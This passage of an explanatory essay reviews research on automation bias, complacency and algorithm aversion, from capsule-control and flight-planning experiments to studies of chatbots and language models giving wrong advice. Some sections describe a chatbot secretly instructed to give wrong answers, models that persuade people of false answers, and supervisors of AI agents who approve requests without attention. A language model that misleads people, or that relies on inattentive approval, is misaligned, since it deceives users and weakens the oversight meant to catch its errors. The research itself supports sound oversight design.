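| No failure, 20 correct diagnoses | 3 of 22 |
| One failure, then 5 correct diagnoses | 0 of 22 |
| One failure, then 20 correct diagnoses | 2 of 22 |

Seeing the aid fail once cut the share of students who followed the wrong diagnosis from about 20% to about 5%. All the students had heard the same warning that the aid could fail, so the experience had an effect beyond that of the warning. This qualifies the earlier claim that training can't prevent automation bias, and some training programmes now build on the effect. The students who had seen the failure regained their trust in the aid after about 20 correct diagnoses, but they still checked 97% of the necessary readings, against 92% for the others.

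The results give less support to the idea that a long run of good advice makes people careless. Trust rose during the run, but the students opened as many of the necessary readings at the end as at the beginning, and they were no more likely to follow wrong advice after twenty correct diagnoses than after five. A session of a few hours may be too short to show the effect, since Manzey and colleagues note that such habits usually develop over months or years. Error rates also vary widely between experiments, and in two earlier studies with a similar aid, 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis.

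### Three routes to a commission error

Eleven students in the second experiment followed the aid's wrong diagnosis. Six had not opened all the readings they needed. One had opened them and could report that they contradicted the aid, but followed it anyway and could not give a clear reason. The other four had opened everything but could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of them said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as the wrong diagnosis implied, when it was much lower. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". Only four of the 77 students who caught the error had similar gaps in their memory.

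The numbers are small, but a planner could place a bad shampoo order for any of these reasons, and her employer would have to respond differently to each.

If a planner never opens the promotion calendar, she needs more time or an easier check. Her employer could give her fewer products to review, or list the promotions the model used beside the forecast. Results from students who checked diagnoses suggest that ease matters. They opened 98% of the necessary readings when a diagnosis took two readings to check, but completed only 91% of the steps when they also had to intervene in the system.

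The planner may open the calendar, see that the promotion isn't there, and decide that the system must know about it some other way. Making the check easier won't help her, because she already has the evidence but gives it too little weight. She needs a basis for weighing it, such as a record of how far the forecast fell short the last few times marketing forgot to enter a promotion. She may also need to know that nobody will punish her for a reasonable override that fails. Only one student discounted the evidence in this way, but the same error can do great harm in an organisation. Kahn and colleagues describe how people at the UK Post Office accepted the output of a faulty accounting system despite substantial evidence against it, which led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches.

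Or she may open the calendar, look through it, and wrongly conclude that the promotion is there. This error is the hardest to detect because a log of her clicks would show a complete check. Requiring her to open the calendar, or to tick a box confirming that she has, would not help. Asking her to write down what the calendar shows for that week might work better, because she would have to read it. Manzey and colleagues did not test any of these remedies, so these judgments are inferences from how the errors arose.

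### Missing advice and wrong advice

An aid can also fail by giving no advice. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) compared this failure with wrong advice in another process-control simulation. Participants first worked through several trials in which the aid was always right. Then, without warning, the aid either disappeared or gave wrong advice. Both failures made people less accurate, but wrong advice had a much larger effect. Losing the aid mostly made people slower.

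Wickens and colleagues interpret the effect of missing advice as complacency and the effect of wrong advice as automation bias. They conclude that an aid should show when its advice is less certain. The comparison may not apply to every omission error, though. A planner whose forecast fails to appear knows she has to make one herself, but when a product is missing from the morning's list of problems, the list looks the same as it would if nothing were wrong with that product.

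The harm from wrong advice may also depend on whether an aid only describes the situation or also recommends an action. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) gave pilots one of two aids for dealing with ice on the aircraft. One identified whether the ice was on the wings or the tail, and the other also told the pilot what to do. As Manzey and colleagues summarise the results, pilots made better decisions with either aid than with none when the aid was accurate, and worse decisions when it was not. Inaccurate information did more harm when the aid told pilots what to do, and they followed it even when they could feel the aircraft behaving in a way that contradicted it. Rovira and colleagues (2007) similarly found that wrong advice in a military command task did the most damage when the aid named a single best decision.

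A likely reason is that people given information about a situation have to work out what to do, and may notice a contradiction in the process. A planner who sees "forecast 1,000, no promotion" still has to decide how much to order, whereas one who sees "order 850" only has to approve it.

Other results don't fit this pattern. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, 6 of 14 students followed the wrong diagnosis when the aid only diagnosed, 7 of 14 when it also listed actions and 5 of 14 when it carried them out. With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Lorenz and colleagues (2002), using an earlier version of the simulation, found the opposite pattern. People spent more time checking an aid that acted unless they vetoed it than one that only recommended actions, and they coped better when the automation later failed completely.

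The extra checking that Lorenz and colleagues saw may have come from the veto's fixed waiting period. The aid didn't act until the period ended, so people saved no time by approving quickly. The students who used Manzey and colleagues' most automated aid could approve at once, and they did so sooner than the other students. Strong practice effects also make the Lorenz study hard to interpret.

Highly automated aids bring larger benefits and larger risks. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, compares them to trees, which fall harder the taller they are. A firm deciding whether its system should recommend orders or only show forecasts has to weigh the time that sound recommendations save against the extra faulty plans that its planners will accept.

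### Whether checking less is a bias

People often have good reason not to check more than they do, so checking little isn't necessarily a bias. Economists call this rational inattention. Because attention is limited, a sensible person ignores information that isn't worth the effort of reading. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* makes the related point that people with limited time and mental capacity may accept a language model's output unchecked when verifying it would take more than they can spare.

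The argument can be put in the terms used earlier for overrides. Let *f* be the share of plans that are faulty, *d* the share of faults that a check would catch and *c* the cost of the check. *G* is again the gain from replacing a faulty plan. Leaving false alarms aside, a check pays when

*f* × *d* × *G* > *c*

Suppose that 5% of orders are faulty, and that a ten-minute check costs £5 of the planner's time and catches 60% of faults. The check is worth £90 on average if correcting a faulty order gains £3,000, but only £1.50 if it gains £50, so the planner should make the check in the first case and skip it in the second. If a better model reduces the share of faulty orders to 0.1%, the check is worth only £1.80 even when a correction gains £3,000, which is less than the check costs.

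A missed fault therefore doesn't prove that someone was complacent, because a planner who skips only the checks that aren't worth making will still miss a fault now and then. To show complacency, researchers need a standard for the right amount of checking, which Moray and Inagaki (2000) called "eutactic". Manzey and colleagues counted checking as complete only if students opened every reading needed to confirm a diagnosis beyond doubt, but complete checking isn't always worth the effort. The students received a flat €70 for taking part, so a missed fault cost them no money. Over time they stopped opening readings that were useful but not necessary, which even looks efficient.

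An audit is the clearest way to show whether planners check too little. A firm can take a random sample of the orders that its planners approved without checking, have someone check them properly, and compare the value of the faults found with the cost of finding them. Suppose 200 such checks cost £1,000. Finding three faults worth £1,500 each would show that the planners were checking too little, while finding only one fault worth £400 would show that they were right to skip the checks. The sample must come from the unchecked orders because planners probably chose to check the ones that looked most suspicious.

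A firm can also look at how planners divide their checking time. They should check more when the stakes rise, when the model gets worse and when checks get quicker. A planner who spends two minutes on every order, whether a mistake would cost £50 or £3,000, is using her time badly even if she spends about the right amount of time checking overall.

Rational inattention explains the students who skipped readings better than it explains those who opened every reading and misremembered them. The second group did most of the work of checking and gained nothing from it. They also had false beliefs about what they had seen, whereas someone who deliberately saves effort knows what she hasn't checked and can stay unsure about it.

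### Wrong advice from language models

Unlike the older aids, language models explain their answers and can argue for them. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested how people respond when a chatbot is wrong. Participants answered seven short puzzles that tempt people to give a quick, wrong answer. Some had no help, while others could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The chatbot had hidden instructions to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random.

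In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, with 359 people, those without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with it got 71.0% right when its answers were correct and 31.5% when they were wrong. They consulted it on just over half the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", by which they mean adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny in place of one's own reasoning.

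The 79.8% makes the chatbot look more influential than it was, because its wrong answers were ones that people often give anyway. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of its influence. People consulted the chatbot on 53% of the puzzles for which it had a wrong answer. If it made no difference when they didn't consult it, its wrong advice reduced the number of correct answers by about 27 for every 100 consultations, which is still a large effect. The experiment recorded people's answers but not what they had checked, so it can't show which route they took to these errors.

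It is also unclear whether people were wrong to use the chatbot. About half of its answers were correct, and people with access to it got about 51% of the puzzles right overall, roughly 5 percentage points more than those without it. Shaw and Nave say that surrender isn't inherently irrational. People's confidence was also nearly 12 points higher with the chatbot than without it, which is harder to defend.

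In a further experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle made people less accurate, but they followed wrong advice about as often as people without the limit (72% of the time, against 75%). Time pressure alone therefore did not make them less critical, though a deadline isn't the same as having other tasks to do. In the last experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some people for each correct answer and told them after every puzzle whether they had been right. These people got better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% in the control group, and followed correct advice slightly more often. Even so, they got only 45.5% of the puzzles right when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% when they had no chatbot.

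Because the payment and the feedback came together, that experiment can't show which one helped. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) varied feedback separately. People answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model. Some people had a helpful model that always argued for the right answer, and others had an unhelpful one that always argued for the wrong answer. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to rely on the helpful model 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the unhelpful model still persuaded them 48% of the time, and the helpful one did no better, at 38%.

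This fits the capsule experiments, in which students checked more carefully once they had seen the aid fail. Failures seem to make people more careful only if they find out about them. The questions were hard enough that students in a preliminary test got 47% of them right on their own, so most people were unlikely to spot bad advice without help. Planners do learn when a forecast was wrong, but seldom when a model's goal was. Jones and colleagues also found that a conversation persuaded people much more than simply being told the model's answer, which suggests that wrong advice may be harder to resist from a language model than from the older aids.

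*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment in which people with access to AI advice were less willing to say that they didn't know, even when they had an incentive to be accurate. The advice was usually wrong, so relying on it could not be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. This only partly answers the rational-inattention argument, because whether it is sensible to rely on an adviser depends on what a person has reason to believe about it, and Jones and colleagues' results show how hard it can be to discover that an adviser is bad.

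As in earlier studies, good advice raises accuracy in these experiments, and wrong advice can push it below what people achieve alone. But the experiments are a weaker test of complacency. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time from the start, whereas the capsule aid failed after a long run of correct diagnoses, which is closer to what a planner experiences with an established system. The participants were also mostly students and online volunteers.

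The recent evidence on professionals is less controlled. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* cites lawyers who submitted a court brief containing six cases invented by a language model, an error they would have caught by looking up the cases. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which people who supervise AI agents stop paying close attention to what they approve after enough requests for permission. They also cite research on experienced software developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and who assumed that code was correct if it passed its automated tests. A planner who approved an agent's summary of next week's orders without looking at the orders would be taking the same shortcut.

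## How seeing a plan first changes the planner's own thinking

A recommendation can change how a planner thinks about a problem even when she checks it carefully. Layton and colleagues showed how this happens in an experiment with 30 airline pilots, who had to reroute aircraft in flight. Crews do this often because storms move and airports close. They weigh safety against fuel, time and passengers' comfort, using weather forecasts that may be wrong.

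### Three tools for the same weather

Layton and colleagues built a flight-planning program with a map of the United States, current and forecast weather, and the navigation points that aircraft fly between. For any route on the map, the program worked out the fuel left on arrival, the arrival time and the most economical altitudes. Each pilot used one of three versions:

- With the sketching tool, the pilot drew a route himself by clicking on one navigation point after another.
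- The request tool also let him set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the program for the shortest route within them.
- The automatic tool did all of this and also showed a suggested route as soon as it detected a problem with the original one. This was the shortest route that the program expected to avoid all turbulence and rain.

Ten pilots, assigned at random, used each tool. The pilots came from eight major airlines and had flown an average of 9,300 hours as commercial pilots. After about an hour and a half of training, they worked through four cases in the same order while thinking aloud. All could see the same weather data, so the groups differed only in how much of the planning the computer did and when.

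### Drawing a route and reading one

The first case was a flight from near Portland, Oregon, to the Chicago area, with a line of thunderstorms across its path. All 30 pilots went north of the storms. The program's northern route passed fairly close to them, and 18 of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the program chose it, compared with two of the ten pilots with the sketching tool. Six of the other eight drew a route that stayed further from the storms.

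Layton and colleagues traced the difference to a single point on the map, where a pilot drawing a northern route had to decide whether to keep going east, north of the storms, or turn towards Chicago. To choose the next leg, he enlarged that part of the map and saw that the direct leg passed close to the forecast position of the storms, which made him wonder what would happen if they moved further than predicted. One pilot said, "Let's take a look at how much further north we could go."

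Most pilots who got a route from the program never faced that choice. They saw the finished route on a map of the whole country, checked that it avoided the bad weather and saved fuel, and accepted it. One pilot found that the suggested route was shorter than the original and left plenty of fuel, and chose it without mentioning that the forecast might be wrong.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer report by Smith, McCoy and colleagues on the same experiment, describes research by Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth (1979), who watched people plan a day of errands. Their subjects worked on the outline and the details at the same time, and a detail could change the outline. A pilot who receives a complete route can judge the outline without working on the details, so he has fewer chances to find a detail that would change his mind.

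Both kinds of northern route were reasonable, so the suggestion did no harm in this case. The sketching tool had a drawback too, since two of its users left the original route later than they should have and burned extra fuel. Layton and colleagues admit they hadn't foreseen the main result. They had predicted that suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertainty, but while designing the case they too overlooked what the uncertain forecast would mean for pilots who drew their own routes.

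### A case where the suggestion helped

In the second case, a flight from Oakland, California, to Joliet, Illinois, could pass north or south of a line of storms. The southern storm looked smaller, which made the southern route tempting, but that route had headwinds and the northern one had tailwinds. Four of the ten pilots with the sketching tool went south. Their routes used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer.

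Three pilots in the sketching group had never opened the wind map. The program accounted for the winds, so pilots who used its route benefited without having to think about them. Nine of the ten pilots with the request tool and all ten with the automatic tool went north.

A person drawing routes one at a time may miss the best one because so many are possible. A computer can search far more of them and will account for every factor its designers included, but its plan can go wrong if they left one out.

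### A route between two storms

The third case tested such an omission. A flight had just left Cheyenne, Wyoming, for San Antonio, Texas, with thunderstorms scattered over a large area ahead. Some storms reached 43,000 feet, but the aircraft could climb only to 33,000. The automatic tool suggested an eastern route between two large, severe storms. Summer storms in Texas are notoriously changeable, and these two could have grown together.

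The program proposed this route because it treated the forecast as certain. It was searching for a path with no turbulence or rain, and the gap between the storms would be such a path if they moved exactly as predicted. When a pilot changed the limits to allow light turbulence and light rain, the program suggested going west instead, which was safer.

Later tools have the same problem. According to an FAA report on air traffic management software, such tools are typically not fully reliable because they use probabilistic information, such as weather predictions.

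The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group chose the eastern route, and some of what they did beforehand.

| | Sketching tool | Request tool | Automatic tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the route between the storms | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Worked out more than one broad option in detail | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Looked at the weather radar | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Looked at the winds | 5 | 1 | 5 |

Four pilots with the automatic tool accepted a faulty plan, which is overreliance as researchers usually count it. Layton and colleagues don't dispute the count. They object to "overreliance" as an explanation, because it suggests that the pilots accepted the route blindly, and the second row of the table shows that they didn't. Nine of the ten worked out a real alternative, more than in either of the other groups. (Their head start may account for part of that lead. A pilot who begins with a suggested eastern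 route has to produce only one more to have two, while a pilot with the sketching tool has to draw both.)

Several pilots using the automatic tool made the same mistake. They noted the eastern route it suggested, then produced a western one, either by drawing it or by loosening the program's limits and asking again. They then checked the turbulence forecast and rejected the western route because of moderate turbulence at some altitudes over its last third. They had no third route in mind, so they took the eastern one.

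They made two mistakes in doing this. First, they dropped the western route because of one drawback, without asking whether the eastern route was worse overall. Psychologists call this elimination by aspects. The drawback may not have been serious, because a pilot with the request tool found moderate turbulence on his own western route and avoided it by flying that leg at a higher altitude. Second, they accepted the suggested eastern route because it was the one left, without testing it as they had tested the western route.

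Both mistakes would have mattered less if these pilots had considered what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Their spoken comments gave no sign that they had done this for the weather around the eastern route. One pilot who had chosen the suggested route said in the interview afterwards that he would prefer to go west, so he could evidently see which route was better, at least once someone asked him.

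Drawing the route didn't always protect pilots from poor choices either. One chose the eastern route with no suggestion from the computer. He picked each leg by choosing the next point furthest from the nearest storm, and these local choices led him into the gap. He was also looking at the forecast map when he chose his first legs, although the relevant map so early in the flight was the current one, which showed no storms just south of Pueblo. He too said afterwards that the western route was clearly better. Another pilot with the sketching tool flew all the way round the storms to the east and used 24% more fuel than a sensible western route would have needed. The first row of the table doesn't count that route as poor, so it overstates how well the sketching group did.

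For these reasons, Layton and colleagues reject the simple rule that designers should automate less to keep people involved. A person who does more of the work may notice what the program has left out, but she may also forget to account for the wind.

### How much ten pilots a group can show

The longer report by Smith, McCoy and colleagues states that one design "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment". The ratio is correct, but this is a strong way to describe a difference between four pilots and one.

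Suppose that the tool made no difference, and that five of these 20 pilots would have chosen the poor route with either tool. If the 20 were divided at random into two groups of ten, at least four of the five would end up in the same group about 30% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. Even with groups twice as large and the same percentages, eight pilots against two, the figure would be about 6%. The third case alone is therefore weak evidence that the automatic tool led more pilots to choose a dangerous route.

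The first case is much better evidence that a suggestion changes what people choose. Nine of ten pilots took the program's route when they saw it at once, compared with two of ten who drew their own, and chance would produce a gap that large only about 0.5% of the time. The pilots' comments also support the explanation, since those who drew a route talked about the storms moving and those who received one mostly didn't. That difference is some evidence that they were thinking differently, although people don't say everything they think.

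So the experiment shows clearly that suggestions influence choices, but it gives only weak evidence of how often that influence is dangerous. The fourth case adds little. Pilots could pass an isolated storm on the north side, which was slightly quicker, or on the south side, which kept them further from the storm's path. Seven of the ten pilots with the automatic tool took the suggested northern route, compared with five of ten in each of the other groups. That difference could easily be chance, and Layton and colleagues considered either route defensible. A third of the pilots gave up three minutes and about 2% of their fuel for the extra safety of the southern route.

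The order of the cases also makes the result harder to interpret. Pilots with the automatic tool had seen two good suggestions and no bad ones before they reached the third case. Some may have accepted the eastern route because they had come to trust the program, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of seeing the suggestion first. They were also working alone with an unfamiliar tool, whereas a real crew could have talked to a dispatcher.

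An airline choosing a tool would have to weigh the slow routes it prevents against the dangerous ones it adds. Suppose the results can be taken at face value, so that the automatic tool cuts the share of pilots who fly a slow route from 40% to zero in cases like the second, and raises the share who choose a dangerous route from 10% to 40% in cases like the third. If one case in 100 is like the third and the rest are like the second, then over 100 cases the tool prevents about 40 slow routes and adds 0.3 dangerous ones. It is worth having if a dangerous route is less than about 130 times as bad as an eight-minute delay. If one case in ten is like the third, that limit falls to 12 times. The percentages are too uncertain for an airline to use, but the calculation shows why a tool that is suitable for saving fuel may not be suitable for avoiding storms.

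### The repeat with dispatchers

Airline dispatchers, who plan routes from the ground, might resist a bad suggestion better than pilots because planning is a larger part of their work. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, a companion report, describes an identical experiment with 27 dispatchers. The experiment examined when the computer's suggestions improved or worsened their planning and how their thinking changed.

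Smith and colleagues brought the two experiments together in 1997 and concluded that a recommendation shown early in a person's own evaluation of a problem can significantly affect the decision. In their account, it influences how she assesses the situation and how she compares possible solutions. When the program's recommendation is poor, this can strongly influence her to make a poor decision.

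A suggested plan's effect on how planners assess the situation is harder to correct than its effect on how they compare options. A dispatcher who has misjudged two routes can compare them again. But if the suggestion has led her to see the problem as finding a route with no turbulence, she may compare the routes carefully by the wrong standard and have no reason to reconsider it.

### Reviewing plans by language models

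Someone who asks a language model for an itinerary or a project schedule is in the same position as the pilots with the automatic tool, because she sees a complete answer before she has worked on any part of it.

The travel itinerary in He and colleagues' *Plan-Then-Execute* experiment broke the task's stated requirements, so a reviewer could find the fault by comparing the plan with the list of requirements. The route between the storms met every limit the program had been given, so a pilot could find its fault only by questioning something those limits didn't cover.

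Researchers have therefore tried prompting people to question a plan before they accept it. A January 2026 study compared several such prompts using AI-written plans. Overreliance was lowest with prompts about the plan's assumptions and highest with "what if" questions.

That is surprising, because "What if the forecast is wrong?" is exactly the question the pilots failed to ask. One possible explanation is that a general "what if" question leaves the user to think of the right possibility herself. If she thinks of a harmless one and the plan would still work, she may be more confident than before. A question about assumptions prompts her to look for one in the plan and check whether it is true. This explanation is a guess, and a "what if" question that mentions the storm might work much better than one that doesn't.

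### What the remedies would have changed

Layton and colleagues suggest that the program could show the best route of each kind, such as one east of the storms and one west. The pilot would then have to choose between them, and might look at the weather more closely. They did not test this, and their third case gives reason for doubt. Nine of the ten pilots with the automatic tool had worked out more than one kind of route, and four of the ten still chose the bad one. Showing a second option would have saved these pilots some drawing, but it would not have stopped them from rejecting the western route because of its turbulence.

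Showing several options would probably help more if the program compared them on the points that matter, including what happens if the forecast is wrong. It might show that a western route stays clear of the storms even if they move 50 miles from their forecast position, while the eastern route doesn't. The pilot would then see the weaknesses of both the suggested route and the alternative. Layton and colleagues also warn that people may fixate on the options they are shown and miss a better one.

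Another remedy is to show the program's suggestion later. If the program asks a pilot to sketch a rough route first, he will already have looked at the storms up close when the suggestion arrives. This could also correct the errors of the second case, since a pilot who had drawn a southern route would see that the northern one was eight minutes quicker. Sketching first takes extra time, which a crew may not have, and people may cling to their own first answer even when the program's is better.

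Letting people decide when to ask for the computer's plan may not be enough to make them think first, and the tool probably has to have a delay built in. Pilots with the request tool could have drawn a route before they consulted the program, but in the first case nine of ten ended up with the computer's route. In the third case they explored the fewest alternatives of any group, and three of them chose the route between the storms. One pilot looked only briefly at the weather before asking the program for a route, although he then drew and chose a western route.

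The same approach would work for a retailer's demand planner. Before showing its forecast of 1,000 bottles, the system could ask her to list the promotions she knows of for that week, so that she records them before the forecast can suggest an ordinary week.

Stating the plan's assumptions deals most directly with what went wrong in the third case. The program could have displayed a note that the route was safe only if the storms moved as forecast. The designers could easily have written this note, because they knew the program treated the forecast as certain. Smith and colleagues list other sources of brittleness that are harder to warn users about. Designers may fail to imagine a situation, misjudge how their program will behave in it, or make a mistake in building the program, and they can't warn users about assumptions they don't know they have made.

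Pilots would also soon learn to ignore a warning that never changes. Every route the program suggested depended on the forecast, including the good ones in the first two cases, so the same warning would appear on all of them. Layton and colleagues propose an alert that appears only when a route passes too close to a developing problem. Alternatively, the program could withhold such routes, which would make the suggested routes more cautious and sometimes longer.

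Existing systems already ask people for their reasons, but at a different moment. Flyways, which suggests routes to dispatchers at Alaska Airlines, prompts dispatchers for a reason when they dismiss a suggestion and learns from the answer, according to Aerospace America. Dispatchers accepted 32% of its suggestions in a six-month trial that began in 2020, so they were not simply approving every suggestion. Their answers can reveal what the software has overlooked. However, the pilots who flew between the storms could have given a reason for rejecting the western route, but would have had more trouble explaining why they were accepting the eastern one.

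## Why planners change or reject sound plans

Alaska Airlines dispatchers rejected most of the routes Flyways suggested, and some of those routes may have been sound. Rejecting a sound plan is harder to notice than accepting a faulty one, because nobody sees how the rejected plan would have turned out. Planners may reject a sound plan because they have seen the model make mistakes, because they would have made a different one, because it is awkward to carry out, or because it conflicts with another goal.

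### Losing confidence after seeing errors

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments on how people react when they see a model's errors. In the first, 361 people played business school admissions officers and predicted how well past students had done relative to their classmates, using application data such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made predictions from the same data.

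Before the main task, one group made 15 practice forecasts and saw the right answers. A second group saw the model's forecasts and the right answers, a third saw both sets of forecasts, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then made one choice for all ten of the next students: whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay.

The model was more accurate than people in all five experiments. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's when they predicted students' success, and 90% to 97% larger in two experiments in which they ranked US states by number of airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it. Of the 741 people who saw both the model's forecasts and a person's, 610 saw the model do better, but the group as a whole was still among the least likely to choose it.

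Seeing the model's errors lowered people's confidence in it in all four experiments that tested this, while seeing a person's larger errors lowered confidence in that person in only one. When people were equally confident in both, most still chose the human forecasts.

People had some reason to think less of the model. In the first experiment, its forecasts came within five percentiles of the truth for fewer than one student in five, so someone who watched 15 forecasts would typically have seen about 12 misses. But they were wrong to abandon it for human forecasts, which missed even more often. People seem less likely to abandon a model when its lead over human forecasters is larger. Judging by the test statistics, the effect of seeing the model err was weaker, though still present, in the airline experiments, where the model's errors were about half the size of people's.

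Demand planners see their model's errors every week, because sales almost never match a forecast exactly. They may have no record of what they would have forecast themselves, so they can't compare the model's errors with their own. Keeping both records would allow a fair comparison, but many of the people who saw both sets of forecasts in these experiments still chose the worse forecaster.

### Letting people make small changes

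People are more willing to use an imperfect model if they can change its output. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to predict students' percentiles on a maths test and told them a model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts, 73% did.

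A second experiment, with 816 people, varied the size of the permitted change. Of the people who couldn't change the model's forecasts, 47% chose to use it, compared with 71%, 71% and 68% of those who could move each forecast by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles. People with the two-percentile limit moved the forecasts by only 1.3 percentiles on average. People who could make changes also forecast more accurately, because more of them started from the model instead of relying on their own judgment. A third experiment found that people who had been free to adjust the model's forecasts were more satisfied, thought better of the model and were more likely to choose a model again.

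These results suggest that employers should tolerate some unnecessary overrides. A planner who raises a forecast from 1,000 bottles to 1,020 on a hunch is changing a sound plan, but the change does little harm. Her employer should allow it if forbidding it would lead her to ignore the model altogether.

A strict limit would also block some needed corrections, since a planner who can move the forecast by only 20 bottles can't add 400 for a promotion the model missed. The experiments don't address this, because participants had no information that the model lacked. A firm could let planners make small changes freely and ask for a specific reason for large ones.

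### When people prefer a model's advice

In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people usually chose a model over a human forecaster unless they had seen the model make errors. "Algorithm aversion" has become a common name for any reluctance to use a model, which is broader than what the experiments showed.

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people often prefer a model's advice to other people's. In one experiment, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph. Everyone then saw the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound below the true weight, and could revise their guess. Some were told that the advice came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged those guesses. On average, people moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice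 when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from people.

The same preference appeared when people predicted the chart positions of songs and how attractive one person would find another. Researchers who tried to predict the result of the attraction experiment expected the opposite. Although people in the first experiment preferred the algorithm's advice to other people's, they still gave too much weight to their own first guess, and moved less than halfway towards advice that was almost exactly right.

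The two sets of findings are compatible because the experiments tested different situations. Logg and colleagues mostly compared an algorithm with another adviser, and their participants had not watched it make mistakes. The preference for the algorithm weakened when people had to choose between its estimate and their own. National security professionals who made forecasts regularly relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

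Working planners are therefore more likely to reject good advice than typical participants in Logg and colleagues' experiments. They have professional experience, have seen the model fail, and are choosing between its advice and their own judgement.

*AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, a meta-analysis of more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, also found that whether people prefer AI or humans depends on the context. Its co-author Jackson Lu explains in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than humans and that the decision needs no personal treatment. MIT Sloan gives product sales forecasts as an example of a task where people tend to prefer AI. But a planner who believes her shop's customers are unlike anyone else's may think her forecasts do need individual treatment.

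Consumers' average aversion to AI is small. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from about 76,000 people and found an average aversion of about a fifth of a standard deviation. They argue that this aversion depends strongly on context, is changing quickly, and often reflects how researchers study it.

### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

Experienced planners often have their own way of solving a problem, and a model's plan may look wrong to them because it differs from theirs. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes an experiment that tested this by showing air traffic controllers their own earlier solutions as if a machine had produced them.

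Sixteen air traffic controllers from Shannon, Ireland, worked through short simulated scenes in which two aircraft were on course to pass too close. The controllers could prevent this by changing an aircraft's direction, its speed or both. They first solved the conflicts without advice. Each scene came up four times, but the researchers rotated the map and renamed its points so that the controllers wouldn't notice the repetition.

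In the fourth week the controllers returned and worked with what they believed was an automated adviser. They had 15 seconds to accept or reject each suggestion. Half of the 512 suggestions replayed the controller's own solution to the same conflict, and the other half showed a colleague's different but workable solution. The controllers later said they had not recognised the replays.

Controllers rejected 43.4% of their colleagues' solutions and 25% of their own (64 of 256), and they responded to their own about a second faster. Resemblance to a controller's own approach therefore clearly affected whether they accepted a solution. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because they rejected a quarter of the solutions even when the resemblance was as close as the researchers could make it.

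The experiment made suggestions easy to reject, because the researchers told controllers that each one would solve the conflict but might not be the best solution, and encouraged them to look for one they preferred. Some controllers may also have learned from the first session and found a better solution. Controllers accepted 74.6% of suggestions in heavy traffic and 57.0% in light traffic, perhaps because heavy traffic left them less time to evaluate each one. A high acceptance rate may therefore reflect a heavy workload rather than agreement with the suggestions.

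In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn studied why controllers would reject their own solutions. They examined whether 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees, were inconsistent, biased against machines, or unable to tell from the display why a solution was suggested.

The explanation with the most support is that planners are inconsistent. Fourteen controllers each solved the same conflict four times, and how consistent they appeared depended on how much detail the researchers compared. Seven always sent the same aircraft behind the other. But a controller can do this by turning either aircraft, and only three always turned the same one to the right. A controller might therefore reject an exact copy of her earlier solution while still agreeing with its general approach.

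The test for bias against machines was inconclusive. Researchers gave five experienced controllers suggestions attributed either to another controller or to automation. The controllers accepted 19 of the 20, so acceptance could hardly differ between the two sources. In a questionnaire, they rated the "human" solutions as slightly safer and more like their own than the identical "automated" ones. The trainees tested two versions of the display and understood one better, but the version didn't affect how many suggestions they accepted. They accepted 78% of the suggestions based on their own style and 67% of the others, a difference of two suggestions out of 18 that could easily be chance.

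Controllers' inconsistency limits what a system can gain by imitating its user. Imitation also removes much of the reason for having a model, since a system that always proposes what the planner would have done will repeat her mistakes. Westin and colleagues suggest that a new system could start with familiar solutions and move towards better ones as people come to trust it. This could help planners accept a good model, but it would work just as well for a bad one. Westin notes that such systems can influence trust regardless of how well they perform.

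A planner may lose little when she replaces a sound plan with an equally good one of her own, but the lost time adds up if she does this for hundreds of plans.

### Instructions that are awkward to carry out

Some sound plans are hard for a person to follow. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, studied packing workers in warehouses of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. Workers received instructions from an algorithm on which items to pack, in what order and in which box. The algorithm prioritized using the space in each box well. Workers departed from its instructions for 5.8% of packages.

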